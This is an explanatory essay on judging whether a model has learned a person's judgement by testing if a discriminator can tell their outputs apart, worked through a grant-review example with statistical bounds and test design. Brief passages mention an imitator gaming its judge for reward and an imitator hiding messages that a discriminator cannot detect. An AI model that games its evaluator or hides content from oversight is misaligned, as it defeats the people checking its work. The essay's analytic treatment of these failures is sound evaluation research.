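# Testing whether a model has learned a person's judgement by trying to tell the two apart

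## What the test is

A model can learn from examples to judge cases the way a particular person or group does. For example, it can learn to decide which grant applications deserve money or which requests an assistant should turn down. "Judgement" here means a verdict on a case, along with any reasons given for it, reached by standards that nobody has fully written down. One way to check how well the model has learned is to mix its judgements with the person's, hide who produced which, and see whether anyone can tell the two apart. The test descends from the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

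Suppose an experienced reviewer at a research funder has approved or rejected several hundred applications and written a line or two of reasons each time. The funder trains a language model on these decisions, and the model now gives a verdict and brief reasons for any new application. The funder wants to know whether the model judges as she does. When a new round opens, there is no answer key to check the model against, because nobody knows which projects deserve the money and the reviewer has no view of an application until she has read it.

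The case is invented, but the funder La Caixa already uses language models to score incoming proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Human experts briefly check the lowest-scoring proposals, and La Caixa rejects one without full review only if the model and two experts all rate it as weak. This process can work even if the model's judgements don't match any particular reviewer's. Letting the model decide in place of one reviewer would require stronger evidence that it judges as that reviewer does.

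### The steps

In this test, the *reference* is the person, group or trainer whose judgement the model should have learned, here the reviewer. The *imitator* is the model. The *discriminator* is the person or system that tries to tell the imitator's outputs from the reference's.

1. The tester picks new cases. Neither the reviewer nor the model should have met these applications before, since a model can repeat a decision it saw in training without judging anything. A pile of hopeless applications would be little use either, because everyone rejects those.
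2. The reviewer and the model judge the same cases under the same conditions: the same documents, the same form, the same word limit. This is harder than it sounds. When Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, compared language models with human reviewers on 2,267 British applications, they could give the models only the "vision" and "approach" sections. In a blind test, a remark about the budget would then give the human away, and judgement would have nothing to do with it.
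3. The tester hides the source, which means removing names, dates and formatting habits and shuffling the order.
4. The discriminator guesses. This could be a colleague of the reviewer, a classifier that has learned from her past decisions, or another language model.
5. The tester compares the share of right guesses with chance. If both sources turn up equally often, coin-flipping gets half of them right, and the surplus over one half is the discriminator's *advantage*. The outputs count as *indistinguishable* when the advantage stays within a margin that the tester fixed beforehand.

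A claim that a model is "indistinguishable" from a person has to specify the judge and the test conditions. In *Identity from the Outside*, a paper on AI copies of individual people, Brunet (2026) says any such protocol must specify whether the judge sees one system or a matched pair, whether the judge knows the person, how much questioning the judge may do, and what the judge has to decide. The result is then a property of the system, the observer and the protocol together. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) likewise argue on theoretical grounds that an imitator is indistinguishable from its target only relative to some discriminator, which a definition has to name.

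### One judgement or two

The discriminator's task takes two main forms. In a *single-item test*, it gets one judgement and classifies it as the reviewer's or the model's. Mitropolsky and colleagues use this form in their game, where the unknown party is equally likely to be the genuine agent or an imitator. In a *forced choice*, the discriminator gets one judgement from each source and identifies which is which. *DIAL* (2025), a project on simulating conversations, used this form for its human check. For each simulator, annotators saw 100 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, side by side in random order, and picked the real one.

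The two forms of the test can produce different results for the same model. Suppose the reviewer and the model both reject an application. She writes that "the control group is far too small", and the model writes that "the methodology lacks rigour". A colleague who saw either comment alone might well accept it as hers, but would suspect the vague one after seeing both.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a model on expert answers, using a discriminator that at first classified answers one at a time. This became much harder as the model's answers got closer to the experts', because the discriminator had nothing to compare them against. They then switched to pairs and let the discriminator declare a tie. Passing a test on single answers is therefore weaker evidence than passing one on pairs, at least when the cases and the discriminator are the same.

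If the discriminator in the grant example sees only "approve" or "reject", it can't tell the reviewer from the model when they agree, because both verdicts are the same word. The tester has to include the reasons or show many verdicts at once.

### Why compare instead of mark

If the funder could write down the reviewer's standards in full, it could mark the model's outputs against them and wouldn't need a discriminator. Much of machine learning has faced an easier version of this problem. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that systems for recognising objects, translating text and transcribing speech mostly copy human labellers, translators and transcribers. For a transcript, at least, someone can usually determine the right answer by replaying the recording.

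Grant scores have no equivalent of the recording because, as Thelwall and colleagues note, there is no gold standard of "correct" scores. In their data, individual reviewers of the same applications agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.24 (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). Their best model's correlation with individual reviewers was slightly lower, at 0.19, which is little evidence either way about whether it had learned anyone's standards.

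The funder also cannot expect the model to match the reviewer's verdict every time, because she might not match it herself if she reviewed the application again. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, use the term "occasion noise" for the variation that the same person would show on the same application on a different day. They analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and could trace only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of individual reviewers. More than half was residual variation, which would include occasion noise along with much else. A discriminator test allows for occasion noise because it measures whether a judgement is one she might well have given.

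*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much of a standard stays unwritten, using 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rejected, voted on or given prizes. The researchers trained one model to predict these decisions from the texts and another to predict them only from scores against explicit criteria. A program could check some of the criteria, and a language model applied the others from written descriptions. For acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference, the second model recovered 61 per cent of the first model's predictive power above chance. In code, mathematics, law and journalism, the figure was 85 per cent or more overall, though it was lower for some individual tasks. The researchers claim only that the other explanations they tested, such as missing criteria or weak scoring models,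 do not account for the remainder. They do not go as far as calling it tacit knowledge.

That remainder may shrink, because some of it may be possible to write down even though nobody has done so yet. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models could put into words part of what experts do but cannot explain, and that these write-ups improved decisions more than the experts' own explanations did. Still, 39 per cent is a lot to leave unchecked in a process that awards money, and peer review is the closest of these domains to the grant example.

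Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem, partly by choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". It acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. A tester can check whether an output follows a rule, but assessing judgement requires another standard, and the obvious one is what a person with good judgement would have done.

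### Whose judgement

The question that the test asks depends heavily on the reference.

When the reference is people in general, the test checks whether some human could have produced the output. Brunet distinguishes this human-likeness from fidelity to a target person and observes that a convincing fictional character would pass. This version of the test is almost useless to the funder, because a model that reversed the reviewer's verdict on every application could also pass if it wrote like a person.

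A single named person is a much narrower target, and the discriminator needs to know that person. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built simulations of one volunteer from more than ten years of private messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real and simulated replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile, did the same. The strangers ranked one of the simulations significantly above the real replies, while the friends picked the real replies most often. The study was small, with one volunteer and twelve judges, but its result applies directly here, so the funder should ask someone who has sat on panels with the reviewer.

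When the reference is a class of experts, the test is whether *some* competent reviewer at this funder might have written the judgement. Because reviewers differ widely, this is easier to satisfy case by case, and a model could do so without resembling any one of them. It can still fail when many of its judgements are examined together. In one of the funding calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, human scores averaged 4.37 on a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the best model's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. (Each of the model's scores is an average over ten prompts, which narrows the spread somewhat.) Fifty scores bunched this tightly would look unusual, even though a high score on one application would look ordinary.

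The reference can also be the trainer. If the trainer is a company, two employees working from the same guidelines may decide differently, so the tester first has to settle whose decisions count. If it is a stronger "teacher" model, it can readily supply answers for the comparison and can even act as the discriminator. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) asks a teacher model whether a given answer is its own. However, the teacher may fail to recognise its own work. On one set of commonsense questions, it correctly identified only 34.7 per cent of its own answers.

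### Measuring and training

So far the discriminator has measured a model that is no longer being trained, and the discriminator's accuracy is the result. *DIAL* includes a measurement of this kind alongside its human check. For each simulator, it trains a discriminator on 1,600 sessions and tests it on 400 others.

The other use is in training, where the discriminator's guess becomes the imitator's reward. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a language model compares a simulated reply with a real user's reply and rates which one the human wrote on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means the simulated reply looks more human. The reward stops rising at a rating of 5, because a simulated reply that looks far more human than the real one suggests that the imitator is gaming the judge. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* rewards a small student model when the teacher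 model mistakes the student's answers for its own. The student's accuracy on unseen questions rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points in four domains, although the training used no correct answers.

Both training schemes belong to a family of methods that began with *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). That paper trained two models against each other, a generator that imitates some data and a discriminator that estimates whether a sample is real. Each model's progress forces the other to improve. In the ideal case, the generator reproduces the source of the data exactly and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Later researchers applied the idea to imitating behaviour, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) used it to train a student model only on a teacher's written answers.

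The two uses interfere with each other. Once the funder has trained its model to defeat a particular discriminator, that discriminator's failure is poor evidence that any other would fail. To measure the model after such training, the funder needs a discriminator the model wasn't trained against.

### The inference

Suppose the funder does everything right, and the reviewer's closest colleague, looking at pairs, does no better than a coin. The tempting conclusion has four lines:

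1. The discriminator cannot tell the model's judgements from the reviewer's.
2. So the judgements are alike.
3. So the model has learned her judgement.
4. So the model will behave as she would.

Each "so" needs its own assumption. The first assumes that the discriminator can detect the differences that matter. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a human who always produces photos of cat drawings and an imitator whose photos carry hidden messages; a discriminator that cannot detect the messages will find nothing wrong. The second, from alike outputs to learned judgement, assumes that the likeness is not mainly in the phrasing and that the test cases were hard enough to bring out a difference. The last line covers applications unlike any in the test, including ones from applicants who know that a model will read them.

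## What a discriminator's accuracy measures

If the reviewer's colleague guesses right on half of the trials, the judgements may contain no information about their source, so that no discriminator could have done better. This is a *failure of encoding*. The same accuracy could also result from a *failure of readout*, where the judgements contain this information but the colleague doesn't use it. The first step in telling the two apart is to work out the best accuracy any discriminator could have achieved.

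### The best possible accuracy

Imagine that only three comments ever appear on rejected applications, and that the reviewer and the model use them at different rates.

| Comment | Reviewer | Model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The control group is too small" | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| "The budget is unrealistic" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "The methodology lacks rigour" | 20% | 50% | 20% |

A discriminator that knows these rates should name whichever source uses the comment more often. It then errs only when the comment came from the other source. Schnell (2026) uses this to derive the total error in *Who Wrote This?*. When the two sources are equally likely, each possible output adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to the error. Here the smaller probabilities sum to 70 per cent, so the lowest possible error is 35 per cent and the highest possible accuracy is 65 per cent.

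The sum of the smaller probabilities is the overlap of the two distributions. One minus the overlap is the *total variation distance*, or TV, which is 0.3 in this example. Adding up the absolute differences between the two columns and halving the result gives the same number. In general:

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

If TV is 0, both sources produce any given output equally often, and no discriminator can do better than chance. Perfect accuracy requires a TV of 1, which means that no output could have come from both sources. Between these extremes, a better discriminator can get closer to the maximum accuracy that TV allows but cannot exceed it.

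In practice nobody knows the rates, because the number of possible comments is enormous. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, call estimating TV between real text distributions from finite samples extremely challenging. As a workaround, they sorted a model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of group labels. By this measure, larger versions of the language model GPT-2 were closer to human web text than smaller ones. The result shows a trend but not the TV of the texts themselves, because reducing the vocabulary to five labels discards nearly everything a reader would notice.

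The formula also depends on the two sources being equally likely. If the model had written nine comments out of ten, a discriminator that always answered "the model" would be right 90 per cent of the time without having detected anything. Schnell gives a classroom example of the same problem, in which a detector catches 95 per cent of AI-written essays and clears 95 per cent of human ones. If only 1 per cent of the essays come from an AI, only about 16 per cent of those the detector flags are AI-written. With equal numbers of each, the figure would be 95 per cent.

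### Scores and forced choices

Many discriminators return a score instead of a verdict, and the tester then picks a threshold above which a comment counts as the model's. A lower threshold catches more of the model's comments but also flags more of the reviewer's by mistake. The *ROC curve* plots the share of the model's comments caught against the share of the reviewer's comments flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

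This area is also the probability that a random output from the model scores higher than a random output from the reviewer, with ties counting half. So it equals the discriminator's accuracy in a forced choice, provided the discriminator scores the two outputs separately and picks the one with the higher score.

Sadasivan and colleagues prove a ceiling for this quantity as well:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

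At any threshold, the rate of correct flags can exceed the rate of false ones by at most TV, so the curve can't rise above a line TV higher than the diagonal. The part of the plot above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and subtracting its area from 1 gives the formula.

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.68 and the best accuracy on single items is 60 per cent. At a TV of 0.5, these limits rise to 0.875 and 75 per cent. Catching 90 per cent of the model's outputs while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the reviewer's requires a TV of at least 0.89.

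Not every pair of sources reaches the AUROC ceiling. The ceiling in the three-comment example is 0.755, but the best discriminator gets only 69.5 per cent of forced choices right. This is better than its 65 per cent on single comments because it has two outputs to compare. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector always reaches the ceiling if it compares how likely the text is under each source. The three comments are a counterexample. Sadasivan and colleagues make the weaker, correct claim that for any human distribution there is *some* model distribution for which a detector can reach the ceiling.

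### What the discriminator gets to see

The highest accuracy a discriminator can reach depends on what the tester shows it, and a small change in that material can raise or lower the limit considerably.

Suppose the reviewer approves 70 per cent of applications and would approve the same ones every time. The model has learned only her approval rate, so it approves each application at random with probability 0.7, regardless of its contents.

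Both sources produce "approve" 70 per cent of the time, so if the discriminator sees only verdicts, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent.

Now the tester shows each application together with its verdict.

- On the 70 per cent of applications that the reviewer approves, she says "approve" with probability 1 and the model with probability 0.7. TV on these is 0.3.
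- On the 30 per cent that she rejects, she says "reject" with probability 1 and the model with probability 0.3. TV on these is 0.7.
- Averaged over all applications, TV is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the best possible accuracy is 71 per cent.

The model is the same in both tests. A tester could truthfully report that its verdicts are "statistically indistinguishable" from the person's, but that would not show whether the model judges applications as she does.

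Only a discriminator who knows what the reviewer would decide on each application can reach 71 per cent. A colleague who predicts her verdict correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever way it goes, can reach about 63 per cent. Someone who has no idea what she would decide stays at 50. (If the reviewer's own verdicts varied from day to day, the ceiling itself would usually be lower.)

The ceiling also depends on the choice of cases. It would rise to 85 per cent if the tester used only applications that the reviewer would reject, and fall to 65 per cent with only those she would approve. Schnell points out that each way of choosing questions produces its own pair of distributions, and that the best way is the one with the largest TV. Letting the questioner choose each question in light of earlier answers can't lower that maximum, because the questioner can always ignore the answers. So a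 colleague who can pick the next application after seeing the last verdict has a ceiling at least as high as one who gets a fixed pile.

Extra information never lowers the ceiling, though it may well confuse an actual colleague.

### Why success proves more than failure

No discriminator's true accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2, so a true accuracy above one half gives a positive lower bound on TV. If the colleague's true accuracy is 71 per cent, TV is at least 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42, whatever method she used. An accuracy of 50 per cent implies only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two sources.

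Reliably telling the model's outputs from the person's proves that they differ, but failing to do so shows only that this particular discriminator didn't find a difference. The discriminator has to be tested on new cases, because a classifier can memorise the labels of its training examples and score perfectly on them even if the two sources are identical.

A discriminator may tell the model and the person apart by something other than their judgement. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, tried to rank image generators by training a classifier to separate generated pictures of bedrooms and faces from real photographs. The classifier was nearly always right for every generator, however good or bad the pictures looked, because all the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels.

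The researchers then ran every image through a network already trained on natural photographs and gave the classifier only the network's summary of each image. The results varied from generator to generator, and the researchers think the rankings could help people choose a generator. The funder does something similar when it strips out formatting before the test, giving up the chance to detect some real differences because it doesn't care about them. But a summary that removes the checkerboard could also remove a real difference in judgement.

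### Training a classifier to look for a difference

Instead of relying on a colleague's impression, the funder could train a classifier on the reviewer's and the model's judgements and see whether it learns to separate them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe how to turn this into a statistical test, a *classifier two-sample test*:

1. Collect equal numbers of outputs from both sources and label each with its source.
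2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Work out how often pure guessing would do at least as well.

The last step is easy because, if the sources are identical, the number of right answers in n trials has the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses.

One check of the test used papers from a machine-learning conference. At a 1 per cent significance level, the test distinguished papers on learning theory from papers on deep learning in all 500 repetitions. When both samples consisted of papers on Bayesian inference, it wrongly found a difference in 0.2 per cent of repetitions.

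A classifier has some advantages over a colleague. It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for, and the tester can see which cases it was most confident about. The funder could also run the test once on the applications that the model learned from and once on new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest this comparison for image generators, since a good generator should do about equally well on both. A model that is much harder to tell from the reviewer on the old applications than on the new ones has probably memorised some of the reviewer's decisions.

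The main drawback is that training the classifier uses up data. If the reviewer has judged 300 new applications and the funder uses 200 of them for training, only 100 remain for the test. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training cases, leaving even fewer for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this as a reason not to use such tests on small datasets.

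It also points out that counting right answers is a weak statistic, because a guess made with 51 per cent confidence counts as much as one made with 99 per cent. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's confidence instead. For any output, an ideal classifier's odds that it came from one source rather than the other equal, up to a known constant, the ratio of the two sources' probabilities of producing it. The best possible discriminator uses this ratio. A trained classifier only approximates those odds, so if it fails to tell the sources apart, another discriminator might still succeed.

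### What a human reader cannot know

A human discriminator, such as the reviewer's colleague, has a fair idea of what the reviewer would write but little idea of what the model would *never* write.

Suppose the reviewer uses fifty different objections equally often and the model always uses the same one. Each of the model's comments, taken alone, is something the reviewer might well have said, so the colleague can only guess. A discriminator that took account of the model's habits would be right 99 per cent of the time.

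Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, built a measure to cover this gap. They prove that the best discriminator needs only two numbers for each output, its probability under the reference and its probability under the model. The second can be obtained from the model itself. To estimate the first, with human writers as the reference, they asked twenty crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaged the answers. On a sample of Reddit comments, these ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred, so they seem a reasonable stand-in for the probability.

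Each sentence then becomes a point on a two-dimensional plot, and a simple classifier labels it according to its sixteen nearest neighbours. The measure, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 0 means it made no errors.

The most informative results came from changing the *temperature*, a setting that, when lowered, makes a model favour its most likely words. The accuracies below are derived from the published scores, each based on 100 human and 100 generated sentences.

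| Task and temperature | Accuracy from human ratings alone | Accuracy with model probabilities added |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 71% | 74% |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Online chat, 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Online chat, 0.7 | 54% | 76% |

Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines look almost human to the raters but much easier for a discriminator to detect, because the model now kept to its most likely wordings. When the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president, the human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The raters found this exactly as typical as the model's own headline, but the model would almost never have produced it.

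A grant model that gives safe, sensible, repetitive reasons could pass a colleague's inspection in the same way. Applying HUSE would require the model's output probabilities, which the funder may not be able to get from an outside supplier. It would also require raters who, unlike crowdworkers, know what is typical of this reviewer.

Hashimoto and colleagues say that their measure, HUSE, can show that a model is poor but not that it is good. Any discriminator that works from a summary of the outputs can miss differences that the summary leaves out. HUSE has this weakness because it relies on human ratings, which only approximate the reference's probabilities.

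### Outcome indistinguishability

Mitropolsky and colleagues define a standard that would rule out every possible discriminator, by requiring the imitator's outputs to stay close to the target's in total variation distance in every context. They add that there is no good way to test this, partly because there can be infinitely many contexts. A testable claim therefore has to name a smaller class of discriminators.

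Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, work out what such a claim is worth when the outputs are yes-or-no outcomes. Their subject is a program that predicts, say, each patient's chance of surviving five years. They treat the program as a generator of fake histories: for a patient with a predicted chance of 0.7, it draws "survived" with probability 0.7. The program passes if no distinguisher in the class can tell these from real histories. In symbols, every distinguisher A in the class must satisfy

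| Pr[A answers "real" on a real history] − Pr[A answers "real" on a fake one] | ≤ ε

where ε is a margin chosen by the tester. With equally likely sources, this caps the distinguisher's advantage at ε/2. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies the most basic case, where the distinguisher sees a single person with a single outcome and nothing else about the program.

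Dwork and colleagues set out four levels of access, using a medical board that audits the program. The funder's case maps onto them directly.

| Level | What the medical board gets | What the funder's auditor would get |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Patients with real or simulated outcomes | Applications with the reviewer's or the model's verdicts |
| Sample access | The predicted chance for each of those patients as well | The model's stated probability of approval as well |
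| Oracle access | Answers from the program about any patient, real or invented | The model's verdict on any application the auditor cares to write |
| Code access | The program itself | The model itself |

The random model from the 70 per cent example can pass at the first level if the auditor cannot predict the reviewer's decisions. It fails if the auditor can recognise a group of applications that the reviewer approves at a different rate. Say she approves 90 per cent of applications with a pilot study and 50 per cent of those without, and the two kinds are equally common. An auditor who knows this can tell her decisions from the model's with 60 per cent accuracy. A model passes at the first level exactly when its approval rate matches the reviewer's in every group that the class of distinguishers can pick out.

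Seeing the probabilities helps in a different way. Suppose the model gives half of the applications a 0.9 probability of approval and the other half 0.5, for no good reason, while the reviewer approves 70 per cent of each half. If the auditor can't tell from the applications which half they belong to, the verdicts alone won't reveal the error. If she can also see the probabilities, she can notice that the reviewer approved only 70 per cent of the applications the model rated at 0.9, which again allows her 60 per cent accuracy.

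The theorems give little support for inferring judgement from a pass. At the first two levels, a predictor only moderately larger than the distinguishers can pass all their tests, however complicated the process behind the real outcomes is. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model can therefore be incorrect without efficient inspection exposing it. In their basic example, a process fixes every outcome in advance, half of them yes and half no, by a rule too complex for any of the distinguishers to compute. A predictor that answers "one half" for everyone then passes, which is the 70 per cent example with a coin in place of the random model.

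This guarantee fails with oracle access. The paper shows, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that for some processes no efficient predictor can pass the tests of even simple distinguishers. It concludes that auditors of risk-prediction software, such as the tools that American courts use, should at least be able to query it. The result concerns worst cases, and a grant reviewer's judgement may be nothing like one, but it still gives the funder a reason to let the auditor submit her own applications instead of sending her past verdicts.

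### How many trials a null result needs

The ceilings above are true accuracies, but a tester can only estimate accuracy from a finite number of trials. If the colleague gets 55 out of 100 right, the result may be luck, because somebody tossing a coin would do at least as well about 18 per cent of the time.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the chance that a test detects a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the formula gives the number of trials needed for an 80 per cent chance of detection.

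| True accuracy | TV is at least | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | about 40 |
| 60% | 0.20 | about 190 |
| 55% | 0.10 | about 780 |
| 51% | 0.02 | about 19,600 |

The number of trials needed to detect an advantage over chance grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so halving the advantage roughly quadruples the trials needed. With only 100 trials, a colleague whose true accuracy is 55 per cent would produce a significant result about one time in six. The other five times, an incautious tester would wrongly conclude that nobody can tell the model from the reviewer.

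The trials also have to be independent. If ten colleagues each judge the same 78 applications, their 780 guesses are not 780 separate pieces of evidence, because an obvious giveaway in one application produces ten right answers.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that model and reviewer are equivalent. Even 50 right answers out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40 to 60 per cent. The literature's wording can mislead on this point, as when Lopez-Paz and Oquab write of "accepting" the hypothesis that two sources are the same, though they explain in a footnote that they mean failing to reject it.

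To support a claim of equivalence, the tester has to assume that the sources differ until the data show otherwise. She picks a margin, say five percentage points, and declares the sources indistinguishable to this discriminator only if the data rule out a true accuracy of 55 per cent or more, and also one of 45 per cent or less. The lower limit is needed because a discriminator that is reliably wrong has also found a difference, and reversing its answers would make it reliably right. The strangers who ranked a simulation of the volunteer's messages above the real ones are an example. If the true accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, the test needs about 850 trials for an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence.

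The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, a tester who sees 56 per cent can choose a ten-point margin to fit. The right margin depends on how much the funder would lose if the model differed from the reviewer by that much, so the tester can't derive it from statistics.

### Many judgements from one source

The funder would use the model for whole rounds of applications, so an auditor could examine many verdicts from the same source. If each verdict gives the auditor a small advantage in telling the model from the person, those advantages add up to a large one.

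Suppose the colleague is right 55 per cent of the time on single cases. If she is given 101 independent cases, all from the reviewer or all from the model, and goes with the majority of her guesses, she will identify the source about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 cases, she will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues make this argument about social media accounts, where a detector can read many posts before deciding whether the author is a bot. If the TV between single posts is above 0, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. They put the number of posts needed on the order of 1/TV². That is right when the evidence consists of many slight tendencies, but some differences can be detected with fewer posts. If one in ten of the model's comments contains a phrase the reviewer would never write, the TV for a single comment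 may be only 0.1, but there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of thirty comments will contain the phrase.

This doesn't contradict Sadasivan and colleagues' ceilings. As Schnell explains, the ceilings describe what happens as two distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence it takes to exploit the remaining gap.

A discriminator that knows what the reviewer would decide can identify the random model from the earlier example even faster. The model agrees with her on 58 per cent of applications, and a single disagreement is enough to identify it. After ten applications, the best discriminator is right 99.8 per cent of the time. But if the auditor sees only the verdicts, and the applications are independent draws from the same pool, TV remains 0 however many the auditor collects.

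Independence also matters for the majority vote. If the colleague forms an impression of the source from the first comment and lets it influence how she reads the others, her hundredth guess adds little to the first.

A margin of five points per case can therefore be much too large. A model that stays within it may still be identifiable from its judgements in a single funding round, so the tester has to specify both how many judgements the discriminator sees together and how large an advantage is acceptable.

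## Judgement, style, agreement and correctness told apart

The reviewer's colleague may be able to pick out the model's comments only because the model writes longer sentences. The funder wants to know about the reviewer's *judgement*, which is the verdict she would reach on an application and her grounds for it. *Style* is how she words it. *Agreement* is the share of applications on which the model's verdict matches hers. *Correctness* is whether a verdict is right by some standard independent of her, such as whether the project later delivered what it promised. A model can do well on any of these and badly on another.

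### How they come apart

Suppose the reviewer would reject an application because its control group is too small. The model rejects it for the same reason, but writes three polished paragraphs where she would have typed one line. Any colleague would spot the model, although it judged the application as she did. Some discriminators are instructed to give style this much weight. The rubric in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* has the judging model score wording, punctuation and length separately from content, and forbids credit for smooth writing unless the person writes smoothly. Under this rubric, obviously artificial writing outweighs everything else, even plausible content. This makes sense for simulating chat users, but it could lead the funder to discard a model with good judgement because its writing is too polished.

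A model that writes like the person but reaches verdicts they would not is harder to notice. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with two hidden participants and tried to work out which was someone they knew. The players, ten groups of three friends or colleagues, reported relying on writing style, personality and biographical facts. The researchers then built a system to imitate one of themselves, and that author's acquaintances picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, not significantly better than chance. The conversations were about problems like getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so a system could do well in this test and still approve grants that the person would reject.

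Voice and opinion may call for different methods. Wellyanto and colleagues report that, in Guo and colleagues' earlier study of one volunteer's private messages, further training on the messages captured everyday chat style better, while systems that looked up old messages did better on personal opinions and preferences.

A model can also be right where the reviewer would have been wrong. If she distrusts a new statistical method that in fact works, a model that approves the application has given the better verdict but has failed to judge as she would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that simulations of individual people tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers, when their human counterparts did not. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran 25,650 Turing-like tests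 on six tasks, such as captioning images, and found that how well a system passed as human correlated very little with its standard performance scores.

In *distillation*, a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) subtracts the student's error measured against the teacher from its error measured against the truth. If the student has copied the teacher perfectly, the difference is the teacher's own error. If the copy is imperfect, the difference also includes a correction, which depends on whether the student's departures from the teacher line up with the teacher's mistakes. A student whose departures cancel those mistakes gives better answers than a perfect copy would.

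Finally, a model can agree with the reviewer for different reasons. Say she approves applications that include a pilot study, and the model approves applications from large universities. If large universities nearly always run pilot studies, the two will agree on nearly everything until a small college submits an application with a pilot study.

Matching overall scores are even weaker evidence. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a teacher and a student with similar benchmark results may fail on different inputs, cite different evidence or be unsure about different things. If the reviewer and the model each judge 80 per cent of applications correctly, their yes-or-no verdicts could match on anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent of applications.

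### An inconsistent reviewer

High agreement can also hide a difference when the reviewer is inconsistent. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of applications to renew a project, and nothing in an application predicts which ones she will reject.

One model approves every renewal. It matches her verdict whenever she approves, so it agrees with her 90 per cent of the time.

Another model is a perfect statistical copy of her, which approves each renewal at random with probability 0.9. It agrees with her 82 per cent of the time, because both approve with probability 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject with probability 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1).

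No discriminator could tell the copy from the reviewer, because the copy gives each verdict exactly as often as she does, but a tester who went by agreement would choose the model that always approves. A discriminator can tell that model from the reviewer with 55 per cent accuracy on single verdicts by attributing every rejection to the reviewer and every approval to the model.

If the reviewer reread the same renewals with no memory of them, she would repeat her earlier verdicts only 82 per cent of the time. The model that always approves matches those earlier verdicts more often than that.

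The copy ranks first on the *log-likelihood* score. To compute this score, the tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's actual verdict on each application, then averages the results. The best possible score is 0, and lower scores are worse.

| Model's probability of approving | Agreement with reviewer | Best accuracy on single verdicts | Average log-likelihood |
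|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 90% | 55% | minus infinity |
| 0.99 | 89.2% | 54.5% | −0.470 |
| 0.90 (the copy) | 82% | 50% | −0.325 |
| 0.70 | 66% | 60% | −0.441 |

The average score is highest when the model's probability of approval matches her true rate of 0.9. The model that always approves gives rejection a probability of zero, so a single rejection from her makes its score minus infinity. The last two columns rank the 0.99 and 0.70 models differently. The 0.99 model is harder for a discriminator to identify, but the 0.70 model has the higher log-likelihood, because log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. To use this score, the funder needs the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts.

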